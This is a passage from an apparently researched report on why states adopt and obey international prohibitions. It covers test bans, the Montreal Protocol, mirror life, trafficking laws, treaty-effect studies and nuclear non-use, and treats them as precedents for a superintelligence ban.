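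Moral feeling made it easier for states to join the bans. A leader who gave up a weapon of little value could present this as a matter of conscience, as Nixon did, and others could follow without admitting weakness. But because joining was so easy, it also attracted governments that did not intend to comply. The Soviet Union could bind its rivals and gain respectability just by signing.

When governments stood to gain by cheating, the possible victims were safest if they could retaliate or if inspectors could find the weapons. Moral objections were a much less reliable protection. Their clearest effect was that governments hid their violations, as Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union did by denying what they were doing. Secrecy may have kept some violations smaller than they would otherwise have been, because a government that hides its weapons can't openly train an army to use them or threaten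 its enemies with them. The Soviet programme was large despite the secrecy. There were no inspectors, so thousands of scientists could work on it for nearly twenty years while their government officially condemned such weapons.

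## Fallout, ozone and mirror life: bans on harm that reaches everyone

Soviet officials kept their germ programme going after its accidents because they thought they could keep the germs away from their own cities. No government can shield its own territory from the fallout of a large open-air nuclear test, which winds carry around the world, or from the effects of gases that thin the ozone layer. In 1963 governments agreed to limit nuclear testing, and in 1987 they agreed to cut ozone-destroying gases. Since 2024, scientists have been trying to stop anyone from creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might infect almost every kind of plant and animal. These are the closest precedents for a ban motivated by fear of shared harm, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence cite some of them.

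### Fallout in milk and teeth

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected, and radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Inspectors found contaminated tuna in Japanese markets, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

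The public then learned that fallout was also getting into ordinary food. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. In 1958, a citizens' committee in St Louis, working with scientists at the city's universities, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. It eventually collected about 320,000. In 1961, Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published early results in *Science* showing that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s, as testing increased.

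The average dose from fallout was small, however. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that it peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts a year, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. Even a small dose may cause many cancers when billions of people receive it, but fallout did not threaten any government with ruin. A state that tested a bomb got all of the military benefit, while its people bore only part of a modest harm.

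President John F. Kennedy therefore made a moral case for a treaty against this shared harm, as well as citing the size of the danger. In a television address in July 1963, he granted that the number of children with cancer might seem statistically small compared with natural hazards. "But this is not a natural health hazard," he said, "and it is not a statistical issue." He thought the malformation of even one baby should concern everyone. Going by Finnemore and Sikkink's review, a moral argument about bodily harm to the innocent should spread easily between countries.

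### Why the tests moved underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already tried a voluntary pause, stopping their tests in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the Soviet restart and atmospheric tests in April 1962. Both governments knew about the fallout by then, so fear of it was not enough to keep either from testing.

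The negotiators had hoped to ban all tests, but they could not agree on how to detect cheating. A country could detect explosions in the air from outside the tester's borders, partly by sampling the air for debris, but small underground explosions were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected spying and would allow no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides wanted an agreement. In July 1963 they agreed within two weeks to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

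The Partial Test Ban Treaty allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. With this exception, the treaty removed most of the fallout that worried the public without stopping the development of new weapons. America's Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on the understanding that a vigorous underground programme would continue. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. So the powers gave up other kinds of testing when underground tests served them nearly as well.

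They have kept their promise fairly well. None of the three has tested a weapon in the air since, though debris from some underground explosions crossed borders, and some from a Soviet test in 1965 reached Japan. In 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Many experts suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help, though nobody has proved it. Both countries were parties to the treaty.

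France and China refused to join the treaty. All three original parties had hydrogen bombs in 1963, but France had tested only simpler weapons and China was a year away from its first test. President Charles de Gaulle thought the treaty would preserve the superpowers' lead, and the Chinese government called it a fraud. Fallout would reach French and Chinese children as well, but their governments had more to gain from testing. They were like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues, which keeps racing at levels of danger at which the leader pauses.

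A state can also shift a supposedly shared harm onto others, as France did. France had been testing underground in the Algerian Sahara since 1961, so it had a cleaner method. In 1966 it moved its tests to Polynesia, where the heaviest fallout landed far from Paris, and went on to test more than 40 devices in the air. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would test only underground. China continued testing in the air until 1980.

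### What saving the ozone layer was worth

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. In 1985, British scientists reported that a large hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring.

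The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated in 1988 what the original cuts would be worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars:

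| | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States acts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Countries carry out the Protocol together | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, cutting CFCs would have been worth 65 times its cost to the United States even if no other country had cut them. Cutting was therefore the Americans' best choice whatever others did, so they were in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a coordination game. They still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts were worth another $2.2 trillion to them.

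Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths, some as late as 2165, so giving less weight to the distant future would make the figure much lower. But the benefit of acting alone could fall by 98% and still exceed the cost. Some members of Ronald Reagan's government were still unconvinced. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses.

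If the US government was going to regulate CFCs anyway, American companies preferred a treaty that would also bind their foreign competitors. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies went on selling them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

### Penalties for outsiders and money for poorer states

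Some other governments had less reason to join. A small country that kept using CFCs would save money and suffer only a tiny part of the damage it caused. The Protocol therefore forbade its parties to trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later to import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country that refused to join could lose suppliers and customers. This penalty grew as more countries joined, and it was substantial from the start because the Protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

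In Barrett's threshold models, a state that breaks the agreement suffers from the environmental damage that follows, and this prospect deters violations. Ozone depletion was too gradual and widespread to deter individual states this way. Instead, the Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave each state its own reason to join.

Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused nearly all the damage. The Protocol gave those with low consumption an extra ten years to comply, but China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators, still did not join. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

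### The compliance record and the CFC-11 violations

Every member of the United Nations is now a party to the Protocol, and governments report that they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. Scientists can check these reports by measuring the gases in the air, and concentrations of the main CFCs have been falling for decades. In 2022, the UN's scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The Protocol has done well on both compliance and effectiveness, unlike most of the bans in the previous sections.

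Compliance was imperfect. Russia missed the 1996 deadline and kept making CFCs until 2000, when foreign money helped it close its factories. Smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, while poorer countries could still legally make them.

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 as they decay, but that could not easily explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making it.

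Data from the remote stations that detected the rise showed only that it probably came from eastern Asia. In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues narrowed down the location using monitors on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind came from eastern China, the monitors recorded spikes of CFC-11. The researchers used weather models to trace the gas back to its source and found that annual emissions in eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from countries without monitors nearby.

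The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternative and made better foam. China's government inspected thousands of firms and closed illegal plants, though it reported finding far less of the gas than the air measurements implied. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

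The parties did not impose trade sanctions on China. Publicity and diplomatic pressure seem to have been enough, probably because the government had little at stake. The violators were small businesses saving money on foam, and protecting them was not worth an international dispute. A government making a banned substance for military reasons might have responded very differently, as the Soviet Union did after Sverdlovsk.

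### Shared danger or cheap substitutes?

Without the danger, nobody would have had a reason to give up a useful and otherwise harmless group of gases. The EPA's figures suggest that the United States would have gained even if replacing them had cost many times more. But the low cost also mattered, because a government that expects large benefits in the twenty-second century may still refuse to pay a high price today.

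The Protocol provides a test, since it covers some chemicals that were easy to replace and some that weren't. Methyl bromide is a fumigant that destroys ozone, and many American strawberry and tomato growers thought none of its substitutes was good enough. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, obtained exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The CFC-11 violations fit the same pattern, because companies went back to the banned gas when the legal alternative cost more.

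Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. It too is a shared harm, but the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The main gas the treaty covered, carbon dioxide, came from nearly every part of the economy and was much harder to eliminate than the chemicals that deplete ozone. That may not fully explain the failure to ratify, because American senators also strongly opposed Kyoto's exemption of developing countries from cuts.

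Fear of the danger also helped to produce the substitutes. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty came closer. Chemical companies had little reason to invest in a more expensive gas until governments restricted the cheap one. The effects of danger and cost therefore can't be neatly separated. At most, the evidence suggests that shared danger led governments to act, and that cheap alternatives, aid and trade penalties kept most of them in compliance.

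### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on earth almost always uses the same form of each, building its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

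Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might not recognise it either, and many antibiotics might fail. It could not digest many natural nutrients, but BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) points out that common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on compounds that have no handedness, and others get their energy from simple chemicals such as carbon dioxide. If a mirror version of one of these escaped, it could spread through people, crops and wildlife, including in the country that made it.

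In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024). The accompanying report ran to 299 pages. They asked funders not to support work on mirror life and scientists to pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the signatories included recipients of a 2019 government grant of $3 million to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". These recipients' warning is more credible because they gave up a goal of their own, and they were well placed to judge how feasible mirror cells were.

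The danger is still a forecast. Asimov Press notes that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion isn't strong, since short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues that even mirror antibiotics would work much less well in a patient whose immune system did not respond. Researchers can test some of these points with individual mirror molecules, but they would have to make the whole organism to find out how it would spread.

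### Where to stop

Restraint looks attractive even to someone who thinks Perrin is probably right, because a mirror bacterium would have little use. "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous", says Sebastian Oehm, a co-founder of a company that works with mirror proteins. A state would gain so little from being the only one to build it that even a very small probability of catastrophe puts the state past the threshold at which restraint is in its interest. It also loses nothing by being second, so a rival's programme gives it no reason to start its own.

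*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States commit to not building mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and work with China early. But the paper says some people might build it anyway because they reject the scientific warnings, believe they can control the risk, or imagine that it would make a controllable weapon. A government that believes it can protect its own people, as Soviet leaders did, would see mirror life as a possible advantage rather than a shared harm.

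Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Mirror molecules are fairly safe and often useful, because the body breaks them down slowly. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* finds that the risk rises sharply once a mirror organism can reproduce. A ban that began at that point would have a clear threshold but leave no margin for error.

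A ban could also apply earlier, at the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells, and a mirror cell would need mirror ones. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, though he could accept them if nobody then put them in a cell. Other scientists want them now because they would make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. Banning mirror bacteria sacrifices almost nothing useful, but more would be lost if the ban extended to earlier steps, and disagreement over it is likely to grow.

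### Who had accepted restraint by late 2026

The strongest government measure so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report unexpected work of a prohibited kind can lose federal funding for up to five years. But according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new law. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that not doing so could affect their chances of getting federal money later. Computer modelling and design remain mostly outside the ban.

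China's government has not made a comparable public commitment. However, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which took part in unofficial talks with American experts, signed a statement with the Nuclear Threat Initiative reaffirming that mirror organisms "should never be created" (CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity). GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the British government has promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks, including through international discussions.

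International bodies have only made recommendations. In March 2026, the UN board called for agreed red lines and a global forum, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. Others have suggested using the Biological Weapons Convention or restricting the sale of long stretches of mirror DNA. The Straits Times noted after a meeting in Singapore in late September that no binding global prohibition exists.

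The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not fund work aimed at creating mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now pursuing it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column, credits the warning with halting progress in the field. It says this happened because scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the work, the field was small, no state's position depended on being first, and the pioneers were willing to stop.

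This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of compliance. Only a few groups had worked towards mirror life, and none was close to making it, so the selection effect could explain most of the restraint. The temptation will increase as the remaining technical problems become easier. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported an artificial cell, built from non-living chemicals, that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Making a mirror cell would require many of the same techniques, although this cell was not a mirror cell and not truly alive.

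A ban on mirror life would also have to work better than the Montreal Protocol. Foam makers released CFC-11 for about five years before scientists reported the increase, and the violation probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about a year at most. In their proposed strategy, Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early signs of a mirror-life project, and they warn that the first successful experiment might make containment impossible.

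## What comparisons across many treaties and laws show

Past bans differ in many ways besides motive. Statistical studies can partly get around this problem by comparing many countries' responses to the same ban, or how well many different treaties worked. The closest thing to a test of motive is research on laws against human trafficking, which means recruiting, moving or holding people by force or deceit to exploit them.

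### Organised crime or a violation of human rights

Simmons, Lloyd and Stewart (2018) conclude in *The Global Diffusion of Law* that so many countries made human trafficking a crime within a few years largely because governments had come to see it mainly as organised crime and only secondarily as a human rights abuse. Political scientists call this way of presenting an issue a frame.

*Inter-subjective Frames and Rational Choice* (Simmons and Lloyd, 2010), an earlier draft, traces how the framing of trafficking changed. Nineteenth-century campaigners wanted to protect women and girls from the international traffic in prostitution, which they called the "white slave trade". Their view shaped several treaties between 1904 and 1950, but agreement broke down when governments and campaigners split over whether prostitution could be legitimate work. In the 1990s, Amnesty International and several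 UN agencies presented trafficking as a violation of the victim's rights. They asked governments, for example, to let victims stay in the country instead of deporting them, but had limited success.

Western European governments preferred to talk about organised crime. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they worried about criminal networks and migrants from the east. *From white slavery to human trafficking* adds that rich destination countries feared illegal migration was undermining their sovereignty, and that the United States pushed for a separate agreement on trafficking. In 2000 the UN adopted one as a protocol to its new convention against organised crime. The protocol requires states to prevent trafficking, prosecute offenders and protect victims, according to Cho, Dreher and Neumayer (2011).

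Treating trafficking as a human rights issue appeals to a moral motive, since trafficking wrongs the victim whichever country gains or loses. Treating it as organised crime appeals to self-protection, and comes closest to fear of others' use, because a country that tolerates traffickers may profit from them while its neighbours deal with the gangs.

### Roads as a measure of exposure

When a country makes trafficking a crime, traffickers have the same reason to move elsewhere as Nadelmann's forger. The *Global Justice Index Report 2020* describes such shifts as a general feature of crime for profit. A government that fears such a shift has reason to copy its neighbours' laws, especially if the border is easy to drive across.

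Simmons and her co-authors therefore gave more weight to a neighbour's policy when more roads crossed the shared border. If a country has eight highways to one neighbour and two to another, then under a simple version of this measure, a new law in the first neighbour would count four times as much as one in the second. The researchers then tracked which countries without a law passed one, and when.

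Laws spread most strongly between neighbours joined by many highways. In the 2010 draft, the road measure also predicted when countries ratified the protocol, and governments responded to pressure from powerful states and to news coverage about criminal networks.

These results are mostly about timing. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted 33 countries with a law matching most of the protocol's definition in 2003, and 158 in 2016. By then nearly every country had a law, so roads can help explain which countries passed one early but little about whether they passed one.

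The road pattern could also have a moral explanation. If a neighbour's new law drives traffickers across the border, more victims arrive with them, and a humane government would want to help. But we would expect such a government to improve its protection of victims too. Cho and her co-authors tested this by scoring prosecution, prevention and protection separately in 177 countries. Prosecution and prevention policies spread between neighbours and major trading partners, as we would expect if governments feared displaced crime, but they found no such pattern for victim protection. This is good evidence that the governments were mainly protecting themselves.

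It is weaker evidence that the frame caused the laws. All these countries passed their laws after the organised crime frame had become dominant, so nobody can observe what they would have done if the human rights frame had become dominant instead. Neighbours with many roads between them also tend to share trade, languages and police contacts, and statistical controls can only partly account for the effects of these ties.

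### Passing a law and enforcing it

A government that fears displaced traffickers needs to enforce its law as well as pass it, because criminals will notice if it doesn't. Yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found that, of the 128 countries it covered, about 40% recorded fewer than ten trafficking convictions a year between 2010 and 2012, and about 15% recorded none.

Governments may convict few traffickers even when they are trying, because victims are often afraid to testify and a law that deterred traffickers would produce few convictions. But the International Labour Organization's estimate of the number of people in forced labour, which includes many who were not trafficked, rose from 24.9 million in 2016 to 27.6 million in 2021. Even allowing for better counting, forced labour doesn't seem to be declining.

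Some governments probably passed laws against trafficking to please the United States, which grades other countries' efforts in an annual report and can withhold some aid from the worst performers. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons 2015) found that countries included in the report were more likely to criminalise trafficking. Such governments can satisfy much of the American demand by passing a law, so they may enforce it half-heartedly.

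The trafficking studies therefore support the claim that fear of what crosses the border makes states adopt a prohibition sooner. They don't establish that states acting to protect themselves enforce a prohibition better.

### How governments reached agreement at the UN

Charnysh, Lloyd and Simmons (2015), in *Frames and Consensus Formation in International Relations*, studied how the UN General Assembly came to agree on trafficking. They analysed resolutions from its Third Committee, which handles social and human rights questions. For each resolution, they recorded the countries that sponsored it and the language it used about crime, rights and enforcement. Agreement grew over time and depended on how the resolutions framed the issue.

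Lloyd and Simmons (2015) argue in *Framing for a New Transnational Legal Order* that framing human trafficking as a crime made a binding treaty possible. Many states stood to gain from a treaty centred on prosecution, but fewer wanted one that put victims or human rights first.

Charnysh and colleagues describe governments as reaching agreement through "accommodation", by linking trafficking to other issues. They doubt that governments persuaded one another. A government worried about its borders and one worried about victims could vote for the same text without either changing its mind.

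Later resolutions still combine both concerns. A text that Belarus introduced under the heading of crime prevention in 2019 had 80 co-sponsors, including China, Russia and the United States, according to Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019). Its successor, the UN General Assembly's *Improving the coordination of efforts against trafficking in persons* (2025), came from Belarus, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. None of them is known for defending human rights, but the draft condemns trafficking as a threat to human rights and dignity. The UN General Assembly's *Trafficking in women and girls* (2024), a draft that Germany, Sweden and others sponsored under the heading of women's advancement, calls trafficking both a serious crime and a human rights abuse. Resolutions like these are not binding, so governments give up little by agreeing to them.

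### What 224 studies found about treaties

Research on treaties in general covers far more cases, though few of the treaties are prohibitions. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects and found 224. About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The final analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier, one of the researchers.

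The treaties covered six subjects. Only those on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not.

These subjects roughly match the different motives. Human rights and humanitarian treaties usually have a moral aim. Security treaties often reflect fear that others will use a weapon, and many environmental treaties reflect fear of shared harm. So the synthesis found no measurable success for any of the three motives. Trade was the subject that did show success, and governments mostly join trade treaties for profit and can raise their own tariffs if a partner cheats.

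A failure to find a measurable effect does not show that the treaties had none. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary of their own research, Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may simply lack good studies. An average can also hide individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol. To combine studies that measured very different things, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which compares an effect with its margin of error. A small effect measured precisely can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect measured imprecisely. Economists have excellent data on trade, but nobody has comparable data on secret weapons programmes or torture, so trade treaties may look better partly because they are easier to study.

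Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The researchers planned the comparisons by subject and by enforcement in advance, in a protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they probably didn't pick them after seeing which ones gave striking results. But governments may add sanctions mainly to treaties whose outcomes they already care about, in which case some of the benefit would come from their determination and not from the sanctions.

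Studies that measured changes from the moment a treaty was signed found the largest effects. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that effects were much smaller after ratification, and that there were none after a treaty came into force. He and Poirier think the publicity and personal contact of negotiations may change behaviour more than the law does. The pattern could also be a selection effect, if governments tend to sign when they are already changing their policies.

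### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are the largest group with an almost purely moral aim. A government that tortures its own citizens seldom harms other states, so those states have no selfish reason to object. They also can't retaliate in kind, since torturing their own citizens would do little to punish the offender.

In an influential 2002 paper, *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. She found no treaty whose ratification was reliably associated with better behaviour, and several that were associated with worse behaviour than she would otherwise have expected. She argued that governments earn praise as soon as they join a treaty, while hardly anyone checks what they do afterwards. A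 government can therefore ratify instead of reforming, and the praise may even reduce the pressure on it to change.

Simmons replied in her 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* that an average over all countries hides the important effects. Stable democracies mostly respected these rights already. In harsh dictatorships, citizens could not use a treaty because they had no independent courts and could not safely protest. She found improvements mainly in countries between these extremes, where people could sue or organise and had something to gain. For example, countries moving towards democracy tortured less after joining the UN convention against torture.

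If Simmons is right, citizens take over the enforcement that other states have no interest in doing. British Dissenters did something similar on behalf of people who were not British when they used their votes to keep Parliament committed to abolition. A moral ban may therefore work better in countries where its supporters can put pressure on the government.

The two scholars also disagree because abuse is hard to measure. Most studies use ratings based on reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that these monitors have come to look harder for abuses and count more acts as abuse. A country that behaved no worse could therefore receive a worse rating in later years, when it was also more likely to have joined a treaty. When Fariss corrected for this, joining the torture convention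 was associated with better behaviour rather than worse.

The same problem may affect the worst result in the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues, where studies associated the Convention on the Rights of the Child with lower Amnesty ratings and more child labour. Stricter monitoring could explain the lower ratings but probably not the child labour. Still, it seems unlikely that the convention put many children to work. Nearly every country ratified it within about six years of its adoption in 1989, so researchers had almost no similar countries outside it for comparison.

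Simmons's account seems more convincing than the claim that human rights treaties do nothing or make things worse. But the effects she found are modest and depend on domestic politics. The treaties have the least effect on the governments most likely to commit serious abuses.

### Treaties that states would have obeyed anyway

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom aimed their argument about the selection effect partly at two Harvard scholars, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually try to keep their promises. In the Chayeses' view, states that fail usually do so because the treaty is vague, the government lacks money or trained officials, or change takes time. They concluded that helping violators and clarifying their duties is better than punishing them.

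Downs and his co-authors answered that this works only for undemanding treaties. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually gives a state more to gain by cheating, so other states must threaten a larger punishment to deter it.

Chayes and Chayes gave a partial reply in their original article. They argued that negotiations can change what governments want, because officials study the problem, hear from scientists and other governments, and sometimes change their view of their country's interests. The treaty may therefore have already influenced what a state "would have done anyway."

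The synthesis of treaty effects gives some support to each side. The large effects around signing fit Chayes and Chayes, but the value of sanctions better fits Downs and his co-authors. China's response to the CFC-11 violations fits the Chayes view because publicity and diplomacy were enough, though China had little reason to resist.

Correcting for selection is difficult even with good data. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an obligation, known as Article VIII, not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons found in 2000 that countries which accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the Fund encouraged countries to accept the obligation only when they seemed ready to keep it. After she adjusted for this, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and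 Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had been similar before some of them accepted the obligation, and found the effect again. This dispute concerned a single rule with decades of records, so an estimate of how well states obey a whole class of bans deserves much less trust.

Selection may exaggerate the apparent effect of self-protective treaties more than that of moral ones. In an invented example, a treaty against a shared harm has 100 parties, of which 90 would have avoided the activity anyway because it endangers them. The treaty changes the behaviour of another five, so compliance is 95%. A moral treaty also has 100 parties, of which 40 would have behaved well anyway and many others joined for the praise. It changes the behaviour of 20, four times as many as the first treaty did, but compliance is only 60%. The Montreal Protocol resembles the first treaty in one respect, because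 the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile even if no other country did. The governments that, in Hathaway's account, ratified for praise resemble parties to the second.

Selection, in which states join treaties they would obey anyway, does much less to exaggerate the effect of bans based on fear of others' use, because that fear alone gives a state no reason to comply. But it can make moral bans look more effective than they are. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines grew out of a campaign about the civilians whom mines kill and maim long after wars end. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined when a war with Russia seemed unlikely and they had little need for mines. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they decided they might need mines, and by February 2026 all five had left the treaty. Their years of compliance were weak evidence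 of how they would act once they had a military reason to use mines.

The selection effect matters less if the question is about the motive rather than the treaty, because fear that stopped the activity before states signed was still effective. But it is dangerous to assume that the treaty will hold once the fear fades, or that it will bind a state that was never afraid.

### The small number of prohibitions

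The world has more than 250,000 international treaties, according to Poirier and Hoffman, but very few are meant to stop an activity everywhere. Nadelmann's original list had six prohibitions. Adding human trafficking, torture, genocide, the bans on particular weapons and the phase-out of ozone-destroying gases brings the total to perhaps two dozen, and several lack the near-universal support the definition requires. Only a handful rest mainly on fear of shared harm, including the bans on CFCs, nuclear tests in the air and some long-lasting poisons such as PCBs.

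With so few cases, even a large difference between motives could easily be chance. Suppose four of ten moral bans had succeeded and seven of ten self-protective ones. If motive made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 37% of the time. Most statisticians wouldn't take the gap seriously until it was something like three successes against nine, and even that assumes the twenty bans were independent and alike in everything but motive. Real bans don't meet those conditions, because the same few powerful states promoted many of them, and the things banned range from gases made in large factories to drugs that people can grow at home.

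## What surveys show about moral and self-protective support

There are only about two dozen global prohibitions, so researchers can learn little about motive by comparing what states have done. A survey can include thousands of people, and researchers can randomly vary the reasons for restraint they give respondents. Political scientists have done this most often with nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945. Polls on banning superintelligence are newer, and most measure how many people would support a ban but not why.

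### Why no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

Deterrence, or fear of retaliation, is the usual explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but it fits some cases badly. The United States did not use them against North Korea, China or North Vietnam, none of which had nuclear weapons when it fought them, though their Soviet ally might have retaliated. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), calls the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". She argues that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki gradually made nuclear weapons abhorrent to most people, and that American officials either shared this abhorrence or feared the reaction of those who did.

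Only the first group of officials obeyed a taboo in the strict sense. The second group weighed the risk of public outrage, much as Nixon's advisers did over germ weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul therefore prefers the term "tradition of non-use", for a practice that governments keep partly to protect their reputations. A government with no moral objection may also hold back because using a nuclear weapon would set a precedent, making it easier for others to use one against it later.

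All these explanations predict restraint, so restraint alone can't show which is right. Their predictions differ only when a nuclear strike would bring a large advantage and little risk of retaliation. Such cases are rare in history, but researchers can easily describe hypothetical ones in a survey.

### How much military advantage outweighs the aversion

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the expected civilian deaths were the same either way. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, but the conventional strike's chance varied between groups. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional strike's chance was also 90%, and about 51% did when it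 was 45%.

Most people had some aversion to nuclear weapons, since they avoided them when there was nothing to gain. But about a third of the public set that aversion aside for a better chance of destroying the target.

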